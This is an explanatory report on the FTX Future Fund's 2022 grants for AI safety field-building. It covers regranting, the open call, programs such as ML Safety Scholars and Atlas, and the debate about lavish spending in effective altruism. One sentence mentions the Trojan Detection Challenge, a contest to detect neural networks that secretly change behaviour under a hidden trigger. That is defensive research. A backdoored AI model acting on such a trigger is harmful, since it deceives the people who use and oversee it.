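# AI safety field-building with FTX Future Fund money in 2022, and how it ended

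## How the Future Fund gave its money away, February to June 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund that gave money in 2022 to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including recruiting and training people for AI safety. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By the end of June its small staff had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, many of them recommended by outsiders and approved within days. The staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised.

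AI safety is the attempt to prevent harm from AI systems. Most people in this story were mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from systems far more capable than those of 2022. Field-building means bringing people into the field and training, housing or connecting them, rather than doing the research. It includes courses, fellowships, student groups, conferences and shared offices. The usual argument for funding it is that it multiplies the amount of direct work. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, an hour of good field-building can enable many hours of direct work. According to the same guide, the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, partly because of the general surge of interest in AI.

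Most of the funders and recipients belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many were also longtermists, who see improving the long-run future as a key moral priority. Longtermism was the Future Fund's stated purpose, and AI safety was one of several causes that followed from it.

### Who paid before, and who ran the new fund

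Before 2022 the main funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its biggest early grants went to organizations. *Timeline of AI safety* lists $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. Grants to bring in individual researchers were smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page lists $1 million to $2.3 million for each yearly class from 2018 to 2021. The *May 2021* report of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects, shows that it spent $1.4 million across all its causes in 2020.

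Open Philanthropy was already becoming less strict about spending by the time the FTX money arrived. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, argued that committed longtermists' time was scarcer than money, and that her team should usually prioritize saving time over saving money. The Future Fund took a similar view and had much more new money to spend.

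The Future Fund launched on 28 February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. The team had four members: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, who had come from Open Philanthropy; Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) called a driving force behind the project; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined by June. Bankman-Fried and three close colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, made major contributions to the fund's parent, the FTX Foundation.

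The fund's four-person team couldn't investigate hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of grants in the ordinary way, and didn't intend to. They hired no program officers (the specialists who normally run a foundation's work in each area) and described the year as a test of funding methods that could grow very large. When a reader asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead replied that the two had very similar worldviews and pointed to the fund's use of an open call for applications, regranting, and perhaps prizes later in the year.

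### Regranting

The fund gave outsiders, called regrantors, budgets for recommending grants. It started with about 20 regrantors in late February and expanded to more than 100 in early April. It set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) expected budgets to start at $250,000, but actual budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more regrantors near the bottom of that range than the top.

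The regrantor came up with the idea for a grant, found the recipient, handled the correspondence and sent in a recommendation. The staff screened it, mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and approved it unless something looked wrong. They usually answered within 72 hours, and after approval the fund paid the recipient. Regrantors could recommend people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. Aschenbrenner thought knowing many people was part of what made a good regrantor.

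The speed sometimes mattered. In their update at the end of June, the FTX Future Fund's staff gave the example of Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student with a pending offer from a law firm. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity policy. The staff approved it within 24 hours, and he took the grant instead of the job.

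The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later financed the same projects itself, and the staff topped up the budgets of regrantors whose grants they liked. This gave regrantors a reason to back projects that the staff would come to favor, which was somewhat at odds with the hope that they would cover the staff's blind spots.

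A second group, of more than 50 "grant recommenders", had no budgets but could recommend grants through a short form, and the staff gave their recommendations some deference. The staff assigned people to versions of the program partly at random, because they wanted to try several designs and thought some randomness would reduce quarrels over who had been chosen. They did not publish the regrantors' names.

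### The open call and the staff's own grants

The open call ran for three weeks, from the launch to 21 March. The staff published a long list of projects they wanted to see, set no upper limit on requests, promised to try to decide within 14 days, and publicized the call on Twitter. Founders of new organizations had to send a one-minute video. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%.

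A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About 20% scored six or higher, and the fund accepted 18% of those, which accounts for roughly 60 of the 69 grants. Applications that scored lower therefore had very little chance. The staff decided a large majority of cases within about two weeks, but about 12% took longer because they were complicated, late, large or in unfamiliar fields. The successful applicants received $26 million or $27 million in total (the update gives both figures). The largest AI grant the staff gave as an example was $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

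Staff-led grants were the conventional part of the operation. Beckstead and his colleagues funded projects they heard about and thought were good. They made only 25 such grants and investments, but these totaled $73 million, more than the other two channels combined. The biggest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which used the money for grants of its own, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. They also invested $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine.

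### What the June figures show

| Channel | All grants and investments | Artificial intelligence | Effective altruism | Awards of $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168, $31M | 60, $11M | 41, $7M | 11, $23M |
| Open call | 69, $26–27M | 15, $5M | 10, $3M | 14, $15M |
| Staff-led | 25, $73M | 1, $5M | 10, $24M | 16, $71M |
| Total | 262, $132M | 76, $20M | 61, $34M | 41, $109M |

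These are the fund's own rounded numbers, so some columns don't add up exactly. They cover grants and investments "made", without separating money already paid from money still owed. They exclude about $25 million in further likely grants.

AI grants made up 15% of the money. Regrantors accounted for 60 of the 76 AI grants and over half the AI dollars, so the experimental regranting program mattered much more to AI safety than to the fund as a whole. These figures don't measure field-building, because the staff sorted grants by subject. AI research counted as AI whether or not it brought anyone new into the field, and a conference or student group that introduced people to AI safety could easily have been counted under effective altruism.

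*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses the fund's grants database to estimate a higher total for AI, about $32 million, but this covers February to August. For the period to June, it gives the same $20 million.

The fund described its approach as highly decentralized, which can be checked against its 168 regrants. Two thirds of them, 110, were for less than $50,000. These averaged some $18,000 and came to about $2 million, around 6% of the money regranted. The 11 regrants of $500,000 or more averaged about $2.1 million and came to $23 million, three quarters of the money.

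Decisions were spread more widely by number of grants than by dollars. People outside the fund recommended many small grants, including $3,000 to $20,000 each for more than 20 university students to do summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Such a grant can matter a good deal to a student deciding what to work on. But 11 recommendations accounted for most of the regranted money. Even the number of grants somewhat overstates the spread, because more than half the regrantors had made none by June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. Regranting as a whole moved less than a quarter of the fund's money, and the staff chose the recipients of more than half of it.

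### The fund's verdicts and its readers' doubts

The staff preferred regranting to their other methods. They thought most of the regrants were opportunities they would otherwise have missed, saw few that looked harmful, and spent less than half as much of their own time per dollar as on the open call. They said it was too early to tell whether the new projects and new people would turn out well.

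The fund's staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of regrants, by dollar value, without deferring much to the regrantor, and they gave this as evidence that regrantors were not wasting money. The estimate measures agreement with the staff's judgment, so it is reassuring if one trusts that judgment. It also suggests that regrantors helped mostly by finding grants, which the staff tended to agree with once they saw them. Because the estimate is weighted by value, the 11 big grants dominate it. If the staff agreed with all of those, they could have had doubts about nearly every one of the 110 small grants and still reached 80%. The figure is therefore almost no evidence about the stipends and career grants that mattered most for field-building.

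The open call disappointed the fund's staff. They had hoped to attract startup founders from outside the effective altruism movement, but most of the applications that interested them came from within it or from people already working on these problems. Their invitation to think big brought requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, although they wanted small projects that could grow. The call took about twice as long as they had hoped. They still judged the return reasonable, but had no plans to repeat the call in the following months. Staff-led grants roughly met the staff's expectations, which were modest because they had assumed from the start that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway.

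Readers of the *Future Fund June 2022 Update* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, were mostly enthusiastic, but several questioned what the fund could conclude from its results. Locke_USA doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone with a full-time job and no ties to effective altruism to work out a fundable idea. If it wasn't, the shortage of outside founders was weak evidence that few existed. Dominik Peters asked whether the comparison of value per hour counted regrantors' time. Owen Cotton-Barratt added that applicants' time should count too, which would probably make the open call look worse.

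Parker Whitfill raised a more basic problem, which was how to measure results. The staff had said they would estimate the expected cost-effectiveness of their grants more thoroughly and review the regranting program in October, but they had given no plan for measuring what difference the money made. Whitfill suggested comparing projects that had just made the cut with projects that had just missed it, or approving some borderline applications at random. He also thought the randomness in how regrantors were chosen might help show what kind of grantmaker does best. All of this would have required checking a few years later on what had happened to the applicants, including those the fund had rejected. The open call had numerical scores and 1,700 applicants, so it looks well suited to comparing projects just above and below the cutoff.

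When a reader called quinn asked to see the Future Fund's unpublished list of regrantors, most of those who replied defended the secrecy. Jeff Kaufman expected applicants to swamp anyone on a public list, and Ryan Carey expected them to game the system. Another commenter, Gavin, thought regrantors' friendships would suffer if people knew they had money to give, but he conceded that secrecy risked favoritism, too little accountability, and an advantage for people who socialized in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many in the movement lived. The open call had offset these risks to some extent, since anyone could apply. No second call was planned, and Gavin wanted to know how the fund would find people at the edges of the movement. Manifund, a later funding site that credits the Future Fund with pioneering regranting, publishes each regrantor's name and the reasons for each grant.

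## What the money paid for in AI safety: courses, student groups, fellowships and offices

The Future Fund's totals by cause don't show how much went to field-building, but its public lists of grants can be used for a partial count. Beckstead and colleagues published two lists with their June update, one for regrants and one for everything else, and by late July these had 112 entries in total. Eight entries, totaling about $1.5 million, were mainly for training people in AI safety or drawing them into it. Four much larger grants, worth about $22 million, went to general organizations that found talented young people or served the whole effective altruism movement, and some of the people they reached went on to AI safety.

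| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | Summer course for undergraduates |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries, costs of a physical camp |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching, events and research training |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Outreach to French students and academics on several causes, including AI safety |
| Siddharth Hiregowdara | $100,000 | Introductory materials on AI safety |
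| Prometheus Science Bowl | $100,000 | Student contest on an open problem in AI alignment |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | New organization to share research ideas and bring in newcomers |
| AI summer residency | $60,000 | Six weeks in Berkeley |
| *Mainly AI safety* | *$1.47 million* | |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.94 million | Conferences, student groups, online resources |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Scholarships and a summer program for high school students |
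| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2 million | The LessWrong forum, events and office space |
| Non-Trivial | $1 million | Career outreach to students |
| *General talent and community* | *$21.94 million* | |

The fund recommended these amounts but may have paid different ones. The sum for ML Safety Scholars was a maximum. The lists are also incomplete. Regrantors had made 168 grants by June, but the list of regrants has only 46 entries, none below $25,000.

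The fund's staff chose the awards to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Atlas and Lightcone. Regrantors recommended three of the eight AI safety grants. Most of the other five probably came through the open call, since the staff counted only one AI grant among those they had found themselves.

Many of the smaller regrants went to individuals. Fiona Pollack was to get $30,000 for six months of work supporting Harvard students who wanted to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and Akash Wasil $26,000 for similar work with students. Other regrants paid for people's research time: $28,500 for Aaron Scher to spend a summer on AI alignment in Berkeley, $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to work on AI safety for three months, and $46,000 for Aidan O'Gara, an undergraduate studying the safety of language models. The 20 or so summer grants for university students don't appear on the list. None paid more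 than $20,000, so twenty would have cost at most $400,000, less than the maximum for ML Safety Scholars alone.

Regrantors also put $525,000 into five prize contests on AI risk. Entrants in the largest, which received $250,000, looked for tasks on which bigger language models do worse than smaller ones. In another, the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants tried to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behavior under some unknown condition. Several of the contests took place at big machine learning conferences, where they could interest established researchers in safety problems, though none trained anyone directly.

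### ML Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit headed by Dan Hendrycks, ran ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022. It published a frank report on the program, so the results are easier to judge than those of the other programs. The organizers saw the need for a course only a few weeks before they announced it on 4 May, and teaching began on 20 June.

*Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) described a nine-week online course for undergraduates that required programming and some calculus but no machine learning. The first two weeks used an MIT course on machine learning basics. The next three covered neural networks, with lectures from the University of Michigan and New York University. Three weeks on safety followed, taught from Hendrycks's own lectures, and then a final project. Each week covered about three weeks of university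 lectures and was supposed to take 30 to 40 hours.

All of the lectures were already public or soon would be, so students could have followed them on their own for free. The grant paid for support that self-study lacks, such as teaching assistants, who graded assignments and together held 16 office hours a week. It also paid for a $4,500 stipend for students who finished the course, reduced by $500 for those who skipped the final project.

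More than 450 people applied. Woodside, who managed the program, admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. All of them had ticked a box saying they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many told him afterwards that they had thought this was an exaggeration. The neural networks section was so hard that students spent about two weeks on safety instead of three, even though the course ran a week over. Women were much more likely than men to drop out (odds ratio 5.5, 80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12). Woodside thought he should have offered extensions more readily and followed up sooner with students who were falling behind, especially women.

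Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, having "naively assumed" that people involved in effective altruism wouldn't do it. Struggling students plagiarized more. At least two seemed to have enrolled just for the stipend, intending to copy everything, and the program expelled them without pay. He still thought the stipend was worthwhile. Most graduates said they wouldn't have taken the course without it, and only five said money was their main reason for joining.

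At the maximum grant of $490,000, the course cost about $7,800 per graduate. The true figure was probably lower, because 100 full stipends would have come to $450,000 but 63 come to only about $284,000, and students who dropped out didn't get the final payment. But the regrant didn't cover every cost. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Woodside for the first half of the program, and the Center employed him for the second.

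At the end of the course, 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one said less important. Every graduate answered the survey because Woodside made it a condition of the stipend, which avoids the common problem of mostly enthusiasts replying. The answers were anonymous, and students confirmed on a separate form that they had submitted them, so nobody stood to lose money by being critical.

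The survey left out the 41 students who dropped out. If none of them came to think AI safety more important, the share who did falls from 70% to 42%. The survey also had no comparison group, and most of those admitted already had some background in effective altruism, so some might have moved toward AI safety anyway. An opinion at the end of a summer course is also weak evidence about a career. Woodside thought the real test would be what the students were doing later, and he planned to ask them the following spring.

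### Estimates of what the courses were worth

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model of the long-run value of several student programs, including its own. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts benefits in "quality-adjusted research years". One of these is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). For each participant the model calculates:

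research years = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

"Role" reflects the chance of becoming a researcher and how much a professor's or an engineer's time is worth compared with a scientist's. The time discount makes research 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed. The model then subtracts the research the same person would have produced without the program.

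| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year of a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years of a talented PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

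ML Safety Scholars scored badly mainly because of an assumption in the model that it would do little to change what its students later worked on. Atlas scored badly because it cost so much per student. The student group did better partly because it included PhD students, who would do research sooner.

I wouldn't rely on the absolute numbers, and the Center didn't either. Most of the inputs were guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. A result could change by a factor of a thousand depending on which of two reasonable views of the importance of research topics was used. Atlas's organizers had been too busy to supply figures, so the Center made generous guesses for them. It also counted only technical safety research, which was one of Atlas's aims among others.

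The comparison with paying researchers directly is even less reliable, because the scientist and the PhD student in the model have ten times the average researcher's ability. One reader who ran the published code asked where the tenfold figure came from. With a scientist of average ability, the same year of work would score about 17 per $1 million, slightly below ML Safety Scholars.

The ranking of the student programs is more useful. If it is roughly right, the Future Fund's small summer grants, which resembled the undergraduate stipends, did more for AI safety per dollar than its $5 million for Atlas. After one summer, the Center replaced ML Safety Scholars with a course for students who already knew machine learning. The new course covered only the safety material and had a much lower stipend and workload.

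Arb Research asked past participants in AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research in teams, whether the camp had turned them into safety researchers. Its best estimate was that the camp would do so for 5–10% of participants. That estimate depends heavily on the people who didn't reply. If the camp converted none of them, the rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

### Atlas and the general talent programs

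The Atlas Fellowship (2022) offered about 100 high school students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer program. The scholarships could go toward any academic expense and, at full value, would have cost $5 million, as much as the Future Fund's whole grant. They soon became a target for critics of the movement's spending. Up to 500 finalists were to get $1,000 and some books. The founders argued that a shortage of talent holds back work on many of the world's problems, and they wanted to let exceptional teenagers pursue ambitious goals without worrying about money or prestige.

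AI safety was a fairly small part of the Atlas Fellowship. In its second year, the program listed reasoning, markets, mathematical modeling and integrity among its core subjects, and offered risk from artificial general intelligence as an elective, alongside climate change and ending poverty. By then the scholarship had shrunk to $10,000.

*Atlas Fellowship*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, records that Open Philanthropy had also given Atlas $5 million by July 2022, the same amount as the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy later gave another $3.8 million in two grants.

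The Centre for Effective Altruism's $13.94 million grant was more than nine times the total for the eight AI safety programs. The grant was for general support, and the conferences and student groups it helped pay for covered every cause in the effective altruism movement. Some of the students they reached took up AI safety, but the grant records don't show how many.

### The Lightcone Offices

Field-building also included providing office space. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021, six months before the Future Fund launched. Each month, it spent about $70,000 on rent, about $35,000 on food and drink, and $5,000 on contractors. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be because Lightcone had started in a flexible WeWork space to test whether people wanted an office,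 then stayed while it looked for somewhere permanent.

About 500 to 600 people used the offices before they closed in March 2023. That total includes guests and partygoers, so it is a poor measure of how many people worked there regularly. Three organizations had their main office there: FAR and AI Impacts, which do AI safety research, and a startup called Encultured. Independent researchers also had desks, and trainees from the mentorship program SERI MATS came for about ten weeks at a time.

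Ben Pace, who helped run the offices, was disappointed to see few new collaborations except among people who already knew each other well. But when he interviewed 16 of the users shortly before the closure, they described benefits he hadn't known about. He also said that one thing Lightcone considered when choosing whom to invite was good standing in the movement, and that major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX was a sign of it. A large grant could therefore help its recipient get a desk.

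The Future Fund's $2 million was meant for LessWrong and events as well as the offices. Spent on the offices alone, it would have covered about 18 months of running costs. Lightcone's other main funders were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A regrantor recommended $52,000 to rent and furnish an effective altruism office in Zurich for a year, which was less than one month's rent for the Berkeley offices.

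### What others paid for, and what lasted

Other funders also contributed to the growth of AI safety in 2022. SERI MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, became one of the field's best-known training programs. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a $316,000 grant to it in June 2022 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Despite the similar name, that fund had no connection with the Future Fund, and it got about 45% of its money that year from Open Philanthropy. The funders' projects still overlapped, since a SERI MATS trainee on a Long-Term Future Fund grant could be working in an office that FTX money helped to support.

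MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp run by the AI safety group Redwood Research, doesn't appear on the Future Fund's lists. The lists are incomplete, so the fund may still have paid for it.

Two of the three student programs the fund helped launch ended within about a year of its collapse. ML Safety Scholars never ran again, and Atlas announced in November 2023 that it was closing. Atlas's organizers said that funding conditions had changed, that the programs had achieved less than they expected, and that some staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves. The third, Non-Trivial, was still recruiting in 2024, when it offered 200 places in an online summer fellowship. Each place came with a $500 scholarship, compared with the $50,000 Atlas had offered in 2022.

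SERI MATS, now called MATS, kept growing. It had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in summer 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). In 2026, Longterm Wiki described it as a 12-week fellowship with groups in Berkeley and London.

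## The 2022 argument about lavish spending

Within weeks of the Future Fund's launch, people in effective altruism were arguing on the EA Forum about how so much money would affect the movement. They worried about free flights, dinners, retreats and scholarships, and about the kind of people these would attract or put off, but few objected to field-building itself. Caroline Ellison, one of the FTX Foundation's main contributors, also wrote about the increased spending. A newsletter, *2022 June Effective Altruism Updates* (2022), lists her post alongside several critical ones.

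*The vultures are circling* (CitizenTen, 2022), a pseudonymous post published on 6 April, was one of the early complaints. It described people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause. It singled out Atlas's $50,000 scholarship as a strong temptation to cheat, and mentioned chat groups devoted to gaming grant applications. But CitizenTen didn't want funders to take fewer risks, test applicants' loyalty to the movement or stop backing teenagers. When a reader asked for evidence, CitizenTen replied that the problem was "not yet very common at all" and that the post was based on hearsay, anecdotes and conversations.

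### Appearances and incentives

Six days later, Rosenfeld (2022) made a more careful case in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. He thought most of the spending was probably worth it and wasn't confident much should change.

He worried first about appearances. Several people had asked him whether flying him across the Atlantic to a conference was a good use of the movement's money. Others doubted that sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was the most effective way to do good. He was now answering objections about spending more often than the standard philosophical ones, and some came from committed members. He feared the spending would drive away altruistic students, especially those who had come to the movement through global poverty and now heard that it had more money than it could use.

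Rosenfeld also thought the money discouraged people from questioning longtermism. He imagined a first-year student who becomes curious after reading a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. If she builds a longtermist group at her university, organizations will pay her for her time, fly her to conferences and give her all the resources she can use, which is a better deal than any other student society offers. He asked how long she would spend examining the case for longtermism, and how likely she would be to walk away if she wasn't quite sure. He had met several organizers who weren't convinced but went where the funding was. He thought the danger was greatest for longtermism because it had the most funding, the most complex philosophy and the weakest feedback on whether a project was working.

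He suggested that student groups publish rough cost-benefit estimates for their retreats, that funders make clear that a travel grant didn't require agreement, and that people book cheaper flights. He noted that anyone living on the movement's money would find a post like his harder to write.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that he had had the opposite reaction. When he first got involved, the movement seemed less serious to him because it was reluctant to pay for retreats, student groups and good salaries, even when they looked clearly worthwhile. He suspected people were acting as they thought an altruist should, without working out what would do the most good. Ben West said that when he was hiring, more candidates asked why such important work didn't pay above market rates than why it paid so much. Hubinger had no strong view on which reaction was more common, and people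 on both sides offered only personal impressions.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the movement had lost a useful signal. Living cheaply is hard to fake, so it had been good evidence of sincerity. Todd didn't entirely regret the loss, because frugality had also led people to skip worthwhile expenses, burned some of them out and kept away people with children or little money. He wanted new signals, such as giving away 10% of one's income, focusing intensely on the top priority, or trying ambitious projects that might well fail, though most of these are easier to fake than frugality. He also suggested that people "nerd out hard about doing good", but one reader objected that a person could do that endlessly without helping anyone.

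Many defended the spending by saying it saved time. Trevor Levin agreed but thought people took this too far. He said they were right not to spend half an hour of a group meeting saving $10 on food, but some went on to conclude that saving thousands of dollars wasn't worth a few hours of one organizer's time. Another reader described a party where hundreds of pounds' worth of food, bought with the movement's money, had mostly gone to waste. A commenter called Linch replied that Open Philanthropy had spent about $200 million on criminal justice reform, in his view a less effective cause, so the cost of the party was trivial by comparison. That is a fair point about waste, but it doesn't address how the party looked to newcomers. The reader who described it said that seeing something like that early on would have made them much less likely to stay.

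### MacAskill's answer

In May, *EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) gave the fullest defense of spending more. MacAskill was on the Future Fund's team but wrote in a personal capacity. He called for "judicious ambition" and distinguished harm by commission (funding bad projects, wasting most of the movement's money or spoiling its culture) from harm by omission (leaving good things undone). He thought omission was more likely and harder to notice, since people criticize organizations that perform badly but rarely blame anyone for not founding one.

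He conceded to the critics that luxurious surroundings and flippant talk about money put off morally serious people, and that a bad reputation was one of the leading threats to the movement's existence. But he thought most of the worst cases were mistakes that people could easily avoid. He praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla.

His sense of how much money was available came largely from FTX. He put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and Gary Wang's at $5.9 billion. Giving away just a 5% annual return on these fortunes would mean donating about $1.5 billion a year, but he guessed that the Future Fund might manage $300 million in 2022. With so much left to spend, he argued, funders should try things out rather than study them at length. If they made 100 grants of $100,000 and 99 achieved nothing, but one uncovered a way to spend $100 million that was 20% better than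 the alternatives, they would have spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million.

MacAskill also estimated that the movement had spent about $200 million and generated more than $30 billion, a return of 150 to 1. He used this estimate to argue for more outreach. In a footnote, he allowed that the ratio might be lower for anyone who doubted that the movement could repeat a success like FTX, but he thought it should still be "much higher than 10:1".

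The 150-to-1 figure depended almost entirely on FTX. Bankman-Fried's and Wang's fortunes made up $29.9 billion of the $30 billion. Without them, the movement would have needed $2 billion from other people to reach even 10 to 1. It may have had that much, since MacAskill mentioned one unconnected donor worth over $1 billion and others on track to give hundreds of millions. But he didn't add these up, so the footnote is a guess.

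MacAskill's $30 billion was "potential funding", meaning the assets of people who planned to give them away, not money the movement had received. The Future Fund's grants and investments through the end of June totaled $132 million, less than the $200 million he counted as the cost.

He used Bankman-Fried's wealth again to revalue the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away 10% of one's income. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated that each pledge was worth about $70,000. MacAskill supposed that Bankman-Fried gave away his whole fortune and the other members, about 7,000 people, gave nothing, and still got $2 million per pledge. MacAskill was right that a few huge successes can justify a lot of failures, but his estimate depended entirely on one donor and would fall to zero if Bankman-Fried also gave nothing.

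He acknowledged that crypto assets were volatile and hard to value, and that total funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes". But he expected funding to grow, and thought it would be a mistake to treat FTX as a freak event. He wanted more varied funding to protect independent thinking, and gave the regranting program as an example. Regranting gave applicants more people to approach, but every regrantor drew on the same fund.

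Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, replied that MacAskill had left out the biggest risk. He thought plentiful money would reward people for deceiving each other and attract others who were more willing to deceive. Another reader warned that $50 billion could vanish surprisingly fast if people mismanaged it, and gave Enron as an extreme example.

### How student groups recruited

Student groups, which the Future Fund backed through its grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, were one of the main routes into AI safety. *Bad omens in current community building* (Hawking, 12 May 2022) argued that some of these groups were driving away the people the movement most needed. Organizers read introductory talks from scripts and logged their conversations with students in contact databases without asking them. Some were running groups only a few months after discovering effective altruism. One admitted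 that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, he would "kind of want to" make them.

Hawking blamed the target of producing "highly engaged EAs", who are easy to count, for leading organizers to neglect qualities that aren't. He illustrated the effect with two invented students. Alice questions the assumptions at her first session. The organizers thank her but don't answer her, and carry on as before, so she leaves unimpressed. Bob is looking for a purpose, finds the arguments thrilling and wants them to be true. An organizer who needs more recruits will spend time on Bob, and if enough organizers do that, the movement slowly fills with people who don't challenge its arguments.

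He granted that AI safety might be an exception, since one person working on it full time could be worth more than a hundred sympathetic machine learning researchers. But he thought a few researchers accounted for most of the progress, and that they all had unusually good judgment. Losing Alices to gain more Bobs could therefore be a bad trade for AI safety too.

James, from the Global Challenges Project, which worked with student groups, agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice but doubted the diagnosis. In his experience, most groups were too small and chaotic to optimize for anything. Their leaders had a few hours a week for the work and talked to people who already agreed with them because that was easier. If he was right, the groups needed more resources, nearly the opposite of what a critic of lavish spending would conclude.

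A Cambridge organizer added that at a recent freshers' fair, people at a nearby table had overheard about ten groups of three call effective altruism a cult, or 1–2% of the roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed by. Another reader gave little weight to teenagers' passing remarks, and pointed out that one could just as easily invent a skeptic who joins and a believer who goes elsewhere. The impression also predated the FTX money. In 2018, someone told the London group that its free books were like free Bibles.

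### Grift, and the view from outside

Later in May, Ben Kuhn argued that the biggest risk of free spending was grift, because easy money would attract people who didn't share the movement's aims. If they only took half the money, the movement would be half as effective, which he thought it could survive. But grifters also seek power, prefer to work with other grifters, and confuse everyone else about what is happening, and honest people then leave. Kuhn drew this picture of large organizations mainly from conversations and the book *Moral Mazes*, and thought that without countermeasures the share of grift would tend toward 100%. His evidence from within the movement was thin, consisting of second-hand remarks about how easy it was to get free things and one grantee he knew who admitted to having only a tenuous case by the donor's own standards.

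Several readers found this too gloomy. One called the idea that anyone could get money "massively overblown", since funders still turned down many committed people and expected results before giving more. Another worried instead that out of ten sincere people, the one best at self-promotion would end up with the most influence. That seems more plausible than a takeover by frauds, and would be harder for a funder to spot.

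*The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022), a New Yorker profile of MacAskill published in August, was the most prominent outside account. Lewis-Kraus could see the logic of spending thousands of dollars to recruit the next Bankman-Fried, but thought it had something in common with multilevel marketing. Almost any luxury pays for itself if an effective altruist's hour is worth enough, and he gave laundry services for undergraduate groups as an example. He also found it convenient that moral philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that humanity's future depended on their own professions. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022), a much more hostile essay, reported that donors had apparently committed $46 billion to the movement's causes.

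### Which worries the evidence supports

At least two of the more than 100 students in ML Safety Scholars appear to have joined only for the stipend, much like the grift CitizenTen had described. Kuhn's prediction was about what happens to institutions over years, but the Future Fund lasted less than nine months.

*University EA groups need fixing*, by a former president of Columbia University's group, later supported Hawking's complaint. It criticized the reasoning in such groups, called retreats potentially manipulative and said that paying student organizers might do harm. The author knew one group well and others through conversations with organizers at selective American universities, so the account makes the problem look real but can't show how widespread it was.

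If free trips were the main reason students took up longtermism, interest should have dropped once the money was gone. Evidence from the Netherlands is mixed. According to Longterm Wiki, 291 students completed introductory effective altruism courses there in 2022 and 212 in 2023, while organizers saw more interest in AI safety programs. The growing interest in AI safety is only weak evidence that students weren't there for the trips, because AI was also attracting far more public attention by then. The drop in the general courses could reflect FTX's disgrace or a broader decline in students turning up in person. None of these critics or defenders measured whether the spending repelled more people than it attracted.

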